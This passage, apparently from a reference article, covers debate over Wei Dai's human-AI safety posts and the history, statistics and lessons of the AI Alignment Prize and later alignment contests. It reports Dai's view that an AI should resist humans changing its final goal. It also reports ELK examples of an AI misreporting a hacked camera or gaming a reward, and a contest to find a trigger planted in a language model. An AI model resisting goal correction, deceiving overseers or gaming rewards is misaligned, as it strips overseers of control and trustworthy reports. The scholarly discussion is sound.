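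The third idea was that several approaches to alignment would speed up some kinds of intellectual progress more than others. Dai compared the kinds that would speed up most to problems low in the polynomial hierarchy, a computer science ranking in which lower problems roughly have answers that are easier to check. Philosophy might sit much higher. In a comment, Dai gave the toy example of a world without nuclear weapons that gets an aligned AI which is brilliant at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. If several countries have the AI, they may all end up with weapons that nobody wanted.

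### The replies to Dai

The hybrid design conflicts with corrigibility, which requires an AI to let humans change its goals. Dai wrote in a comment that the AI should protect itself from real humans even before it detected any corruption, and should resist their attempts to change its final goal. One commenter answered that an AI is always corrigible by somebody, who could be an idealised human. Dai thought some tension would remain, since even idealised humans are not perfectly safe.

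Another discussion was about which human was meant. A commenter pictured a Google engineer training an AI to serve visitors to the company's website. The trainers' faults affect whether the AI learns to help properly, but choosing and training the trainers carefully could reduce those faults. The users' faults are a separate problem, because nobody can replace the users with better people. Dai doubted that "corrigible" was the right word for such a product, because Google would be unlikely to let a customer modify or halt its AI.

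Several people trusted human judgement more than Dai did, for different reasons. One thought gut feeling was the real safeguard, since people would recoil from a grand theory that called for killing a class of people. Dai replied with a case in which he thought gut feeling would offer no guidance. A computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient, and the player has to decide whether it is all right to switch it off. The answer might depend on whether the player saves the game first, or whether other copies are still running. Always leaving the game on would not be a safe answer, as it could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere.

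A commenter who wrote a newsletter on alignment preferred to trust explicit reasoning, which has worked in many environments unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that they can also go wrong together. Dai suggested that people had already exploited such weaknesses in others through Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults, and expected AIs to be better at it. The commenter agreed on balance that some arguments could be both extremely persuasive and wrong. Dai's examples make the worry plausible, but Dai had no measurements of how far human values can stretch before they fail.

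The same commenter objected that real people living through a situation may judge it better than idealised people imagining it, and gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who defended waterboarding until he underwent it himself. Dai answered that idealised people could also choose to have the experience, once they had found a safe way to do it, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

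One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong if they are the standard for judging everything else. Dai had no formal answer, but he compared random reactions to alien situations with values caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, which few people would want an AI to maximise. Another reader argued that if people can never recognise when their values go wrong, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, they are immune. But recognising a fault does not make people immune to it, since people often recognise an addiction and stay addicted.

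Apparently no one before Dai had publicised the comparison with machine learning. Dai found this puzzling and asked whether researchers were too narrow, too optimistic or afraid of bad publicity. The newsletter writer thought most researchers would agree in private that the problem deserved attention, and said that papers on it were harder to publish. Another researcher, who reported having discussed such failures before, disagreed with Dai mainly about how urgent and tractable they were. This researcher had already spent years thinking about how to get AIs to try to do what people want, and planned to continue.

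Dai's most ambitious hope was to work out what "doing philosophy" consists of and teach it to an AI, which could then find out for itself what is good. The newsletter writer doubted that an AI could easily outdo thousands of years of human effort on that question. Dai thought those years amounted to very little computation on the scale of the universe, and was more worried about running out of time. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* has the similar aim of making humanity wiser through technical work on the AIs it uses. It lists three approaches, and the ones that would achieve the most also look the least tractable.

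Human-AI safety has remained a small subject. In April 2026 the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* topic page was still a stub, and Dai had written the first four posts listed there, including both prize-winning posts.

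## Why the prize ended and what it achieved

In *Announcement*, the post that closed the contest, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave falling participation as the only reason for ending it. When readers asked for more, Slepnev replied in the comments that he had suggested cancelling and the others had agreed. His main reason was that it is "not fun to work on a project without growth", even for an important cause. The alternative was to change the contest so that it would grow, but he had no good ideas for how to do so.

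### Why entries fell

Slepnev thought novelty had attracted many of the early entrants and then worn off. In March 2018, when second-round entries were arriving more slowly than in the first round, Mowshowitz had already written that a second round risked being less exciting, and that the organisers had not done enough to tell people the contest was continuing with more money. The second round still received almost as many entries as the first.

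Slepnev also called the prize small in both money and prestige. He thought ten times the money might bring the number of entries back up, but that most of the new ones would be bad. He saw more prestige as the real solution, but the organisers had little to give. The contest did carry some prestige, since the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley ran a news item about its former intern Alexander Turner winning on the day the results came out (CHAI, 2019).

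Slepnev expected entries to keep falling if the prize went on. A commenter doubted that four rounds were enough to tell, and argued that the decline should correct itself, because each entrant has a better chance of winning when fewer people enter, so the number of entries should level off above zero. If a round ever brought in nothing worth a prize, the organisers could cancel then and lose very little. Slepnev replied that nobody would do good AI safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He said prestige was the stronger incentive, but that fewer entries make a win less prestigious, which leads to fewer entries next time.

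The published totals allow a rough test of the two views.

| Round | Entries per month | Prize money per entry | Share of entries that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | $375 | 15% |
| 2 | 15 | $405 | 14% |
| 3 | 5 | $833 | 17% |
| 4 | 2 | $2,000 | 40% |

The average entry earned about five times as much in the last round as in the first, yet entries arrived at less than a tenth of the rate. These figures support Slepnev less than they first seem to, because the organisers published the number of entries only after each round had closed, so people had to decide whether to enter based on earlier rounds. Anyone considering the fourth round knew that 2 of 12 participants had won the third, which was hardly better than the odds at the start. The 40% figure became public in the post that ended the contest, so a fifth round would have been the first in which entrants could see that their chances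 had greatly improved.

The monthly rates also make the fall look larger than it was. Many people enter close to the deadline, so a window twice as long does not bring in twice as many of them. Garrabrant, for example, waited until the last minute in the second round to see which of his posts was best. Changes in how the organisers counted entries may also exaggerate the fall. One commenter saw no real decline after the second round, arguing that the first two rounds had been unusually lucky and the last two were a reasonable steady state for a prize of this size. Twelve participants followed by ten fits that account about as well as it fits Slepnev's.

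Several commenters thought the winners had discouraged other people from entering. One guessed that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research had entered early on, then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. This commenter had felt the same in the second round. The figure of 30 is the first round's entries minus the last round's, and nobody knows how many of the missing entrants were newcomers. Another commenter suspected that people disliked competing with experienced researchers who already had funding. A third agreed, and had stopped thinking about the prize until the closing announcement.

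If they were right, the argument about better odds is weaker than it looks. An average chance of 40% is a poor guide to an amateur's own chance when the people still entering are the strongest ones. Even the first two rounds had only three unaffiliated winners.

Running the contest also took time. One commenter still thought the prize was a good way to spend money, but saw the time it took as the main drawback. LessWrong's page on the prize likewise lists two bottlenecks, the organisers' time and the lack of prestige.

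### Whether the money caused any research

A reader of the first round's results asked whether the winners would have written their entries without the prize. Garrabrant replied that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had been in his drafts folder for months, about 20% written, and that he probably would not have finished it otherwise. He also thought that finishing it had started him writing publicly and led to his later posts. If so, the first round deserves some credit for the posts that won him $4,000 in the second. Another researcher then worked with him to formalise some of the taxonomy in a paper, and entered it in the second round.

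Vanessa Kosoy similarly said, when the prize closed, that without it she would probably not have written her essay on the learning-theoretic agenda, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, and the prize seemed a suitable occasion for an essay that had none. In hindsight, she thought writing it was a good use of her time regardless of the prize.

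Both of them already worked on alignment at MIRI. The prize seems to have changed what they wrote up and when, which is a smaller effect than prompting new research but still useful in a field where ideas can go unpublished for months. The clearest case of a new person starting work is an anonymous amateur who commented on the first results. The prize had spurred this reader to put some actual effort into alignment, mainly because it seemed to show that serious researchers wanted input from amateurs. The reader was confident that the money was not the reason. The list of winners also helped, because the reader had once argued with one of them on LessWrong and thought of that person as an equal.

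Turner's case is less favourable to the prize. A commenter who worked on LessWrong had observed that every winner seemed either to work on alignment full time or to have the financial support to do so. Turner replied that during the third round he was doing research on molecule design and finishing coursework, and had developed whitelisting in his spare time. He worked on it for perhaps five to ten hours a week, on and off for a few months, first for an internship application to CHAI and then as the final project for a statistics course. He wrote his follow-up post on clinginess because Abram Demski had commented that it looked like the most damning failure of whitelisting. Turner worked out an answer in about five hours, much of it on a flight, and spent another eight formalising it and making it presentable. He did have some money troubles, since he had no research funding during the school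 year and worked as a teaching assistant, but the internship application, the course and Demski's comment explain both posts without the prize.

Other people reported no effect. One had considered writing more to compete for the money but did no extra work. These accounts all come from people who happened to comment, and one of them suggested that the organisers survey the applicants instead.

The sharpest dispute about whether the prize prompted work that would not otherwise have happened had come earlier, when Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the second round's first prize to Everitt and Hutter. One reader did not see the point of rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way and just happened to come out during the contest, if the goal was to prompt new work.

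Christiano, who funded the award, defended it. His long-term goal was a world in which people who do high-quality alignment work have plenty of money. He argued that refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway would "save" money only by leaving it with him instead of a researcher. He also thought that under such a rule every winner would need to make it seem plausible that the prize had mattered, and it would become very hard to find out whether it had.

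Commenters added two arguments on his side. The first was that a prize should reward output and ignore motives, much as a forecaster tries to raise an overall accuracy score and treats fixing poor calibration as one way to do that. The second was that if a prize is meant to raise the prestige of useful work, it matters little whether the prize motivated this year's winner, but people must trust the judges to choose for usefulness. Somebody asked the objector to propose a rule that would exclude cases like the long paper. The objector did not want a rule, because people would learn to game it, and preferred to let the judges decide such cases.

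Christiano's position is easier to defend if the prize was meant to fund the field than if it was meant to get more work done for $60,000. The organisers had asked for "more and better work" in their first call, and commenters who took that literally felt let down. One wrote after the fourth round that the prize had become a reward for the best recent work on alignment, when it should have paid for work that would not otherwise exist.

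Another commenter accepted that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway, taken alone, wastes money, but thought one year was too short a test. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, a new prize will at first go to them. Others who could reach that level will put in the effort only once they believe the rewards will continue. Expecting them to beat the best existing work within about six months means assuming that progress on alignment is fairly easy and that many people are capable of it. The commenter therefore wanted funders to commit to paying prizes for a substantial period, so that people would start on ideas that take six months to develop. Such a commitment would require a lot of money and trust.

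The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize never committed to more than one round at a time. They announced each round with the results of the one before, so an entrant could plan for at most five and a half months. One reader who had missed the last deadline was preparing something for a fifth round, which was never held. The contest therefore can't show whether a long-running prize would have drawn in new researchers.

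### Proposals for a better prize

The simplest proposal was to accept nominations, so that authors would not have to put themselves forward. Another was to hold the contest only every two years. A more ambitious commenter wanted to abolish the rounds and pay whenever an advance passed a certain subjective standard. This commenter thought that with enough funding, a productive researcher might expect to make a living from prizes alone, and that nobody had yet spent enough on trying this to rule it out.

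The same idea appeared in a proposal to split the prize in two. One part would resemble the famous prizes in other sciences and aim to raise the field's prestige. The other would pay continuously for good work by people who could not easily get funding elsewhere, minus any salary or grant they had already received for it. The deduction would answer the complaint about professionals without requiring anyone to prove what they would have done otherwise, which is much harder to check than a salary.

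Other commenters wanted to use the money to attract mentors. They suggested giving a smaller prize to a newcomer's mentor, or letting each person win a flat sum once and then earn more only when people they had mentored won. The objection was that senior researchers were the scarcest resource in the field, and most of those able to mentor already did. Paying them to do more would take time from research and from evaluating grants. It might work better to have them mentor teams, to let beginners help each other, or to bring in people from other fields to teach general research skills. One commenter offered about four hours a week to newcomers interested in the learning-theoretic agenda but wasn't sure how to let them know.

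This discussion persuaded Slepnev that a prize for the best work was probably not the best use of money, and that getting more people started would be better. He wrote that beginners need gradual rewards, while a competition offers them a single high-stakes chance. He now favoured something like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons he had learned, and asked people to bother him if he had not done so within a month. One reader reminded him about twelve hours early. The reader thought better ways of funding alignment research ought to be a top priority, and was puzzled that all three people behind the prize had engaged so little with questions and suggestions. One unanswered question was what the organisers would have counted as success. More reminders followed, and eventually somebody asked whether the post had ever come out. It apparently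 never did, and it is not among the six posts LessWrong files under the prize.

### What later contests suggest about money

Slepnev's guess that much more money would mostly attract bad entries was partly tested in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Christiano, offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that the picture still looks fine, the AI should tell the owners that the diamond is gone. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that met the stated conditions.

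ARC judged proposals by looking for a counterexample, a way the method could still produce a dishonest AI. For instance, some entrants suggested rewarding answers that change when the real situation changes, even if the picture stays the same. ARC pointed out that an AI could earn this reward by picking at random among the stories that fit the picture.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, nearly fourteen times what the last round of the AI Alignment Prize had paid. ARC was surprised by how many submissions it received and how good they were, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and about 90% of the submissions fell into a few families of ideas.

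Some good entrants could not win any money. The Alignment Research Center noted in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he could not receive a prize because he sat on its board.

The AI Alignment Awards of 2023 are a better comparison, because they cost about as much as all four rounds of the earlier prize. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Orpheus16 and Olive Branch, 2023) reported 118 submissions on two set problems. One was corrigibility, and the other was goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system pursues a goal that only resembled the intended one during training. Seven entries won between $5,000 and $16,000, and five more received $1,000 each.

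| Contest | Entries | Total paid | Paid per entry | Share winning a main prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, four rounds | about 99 | $60,000 | $606 | 17% |
| ELK prize | 197 | $274,000 | $1,391 | 16% |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | $66,000 | $559 | 6% |

The Awards drew more entries in one contest than the earlier prize had in four rounds, for about the same money and with much worse odds, so neither the money nor the odds explain the increase. The field had grown by then, and both later contests set a specific problem, while Mowshowitz and Slepnev had accepted almost any new idea about alignment. The contests differed in too many ways to isolate one cause, but setting a specific problem looks at least as important as the money.

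John Wentworth, one of the judges of the Awards, wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal was not particularly promising, though its author understood part of the problem unusually well. Elliott Thornley won the top prize for work on the shutdown problem. He said he would keep investigating it, and his later papers show that he did. Another entrant said the contest had forced him to read more about how complex alignment is, which is the kind of benefit Slepnev had come to value most.

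Vanessa Kosoy later ran her own contest for ALTER, a research organisation, with a single prize of $50,000 for the best contribution to her agenda by October 2023. Four judges would each score the finalists from 0 to 4, and the winner needed a total of at least 12. She held the contest mainly to hire people. She promised no mentoring, because she was looking for researchers who could work with little guidance.

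In 2022 Rethink Priorities studied a much larger alignment prize, of up to $1 billion. The study took about 16 hours and relied mostly on guesses. Its author used the Millennium Prizes as a baseline. These offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems, and the author estimated that they had attracted 7 million hours of work in roughly 20 years. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. That works out to about $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion prize and $570 an hour for a $100 million prize. The author expected the two amounts to attract similar submissions, and noted that the size of a cash prize correlates only weakly with its prestige. A colleague added that people for whom money is a major incentive may not be the best researchers. The author later considered the Millennium Prizes a poor baseline, because mathematicians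 value them for much more than the money.

Large prizes have not reliably produced new ideas either. According to the EA Forum, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest awarded $225,000 to six essays about when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. An Open Philanthropy employee later said that the winning essays had not collectively changed the judges' views "a ton".

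Interest in prizes has continued. In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) argued for paying for work after it had turned out to be valuable. Grant-makers have to choose in advance. For example, Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the UK-led Alignment Project would give four Canadian projects up to $165,000 a year each. OscarD thought prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and anyone can check the solution, as in a recent $50,000 contest by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to find the hidden trigger they had planted in a language model. OscarD was pessimistic about writing equally clear conditions for solving alignment. Prizes for the year's best alignment papers were possible, but judging them would be subjective and take experts' time. The prizes could exclude work done at the leading AI companies, whose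 researchers OscarD expected to care less about the cash.

A commenter on *AI safety prizes* thought people overrate a big pot of money and underrate seeking out entrants and giving them fast feedback. The commenter liked the idea of a yearly award from a trusted panel, with some money attached, but thought prestige would probably be the main prize. Slepnev had said much the same in 2019, when he could not see where the prestige would come from. Another commenter suggested that money can help build prestige.
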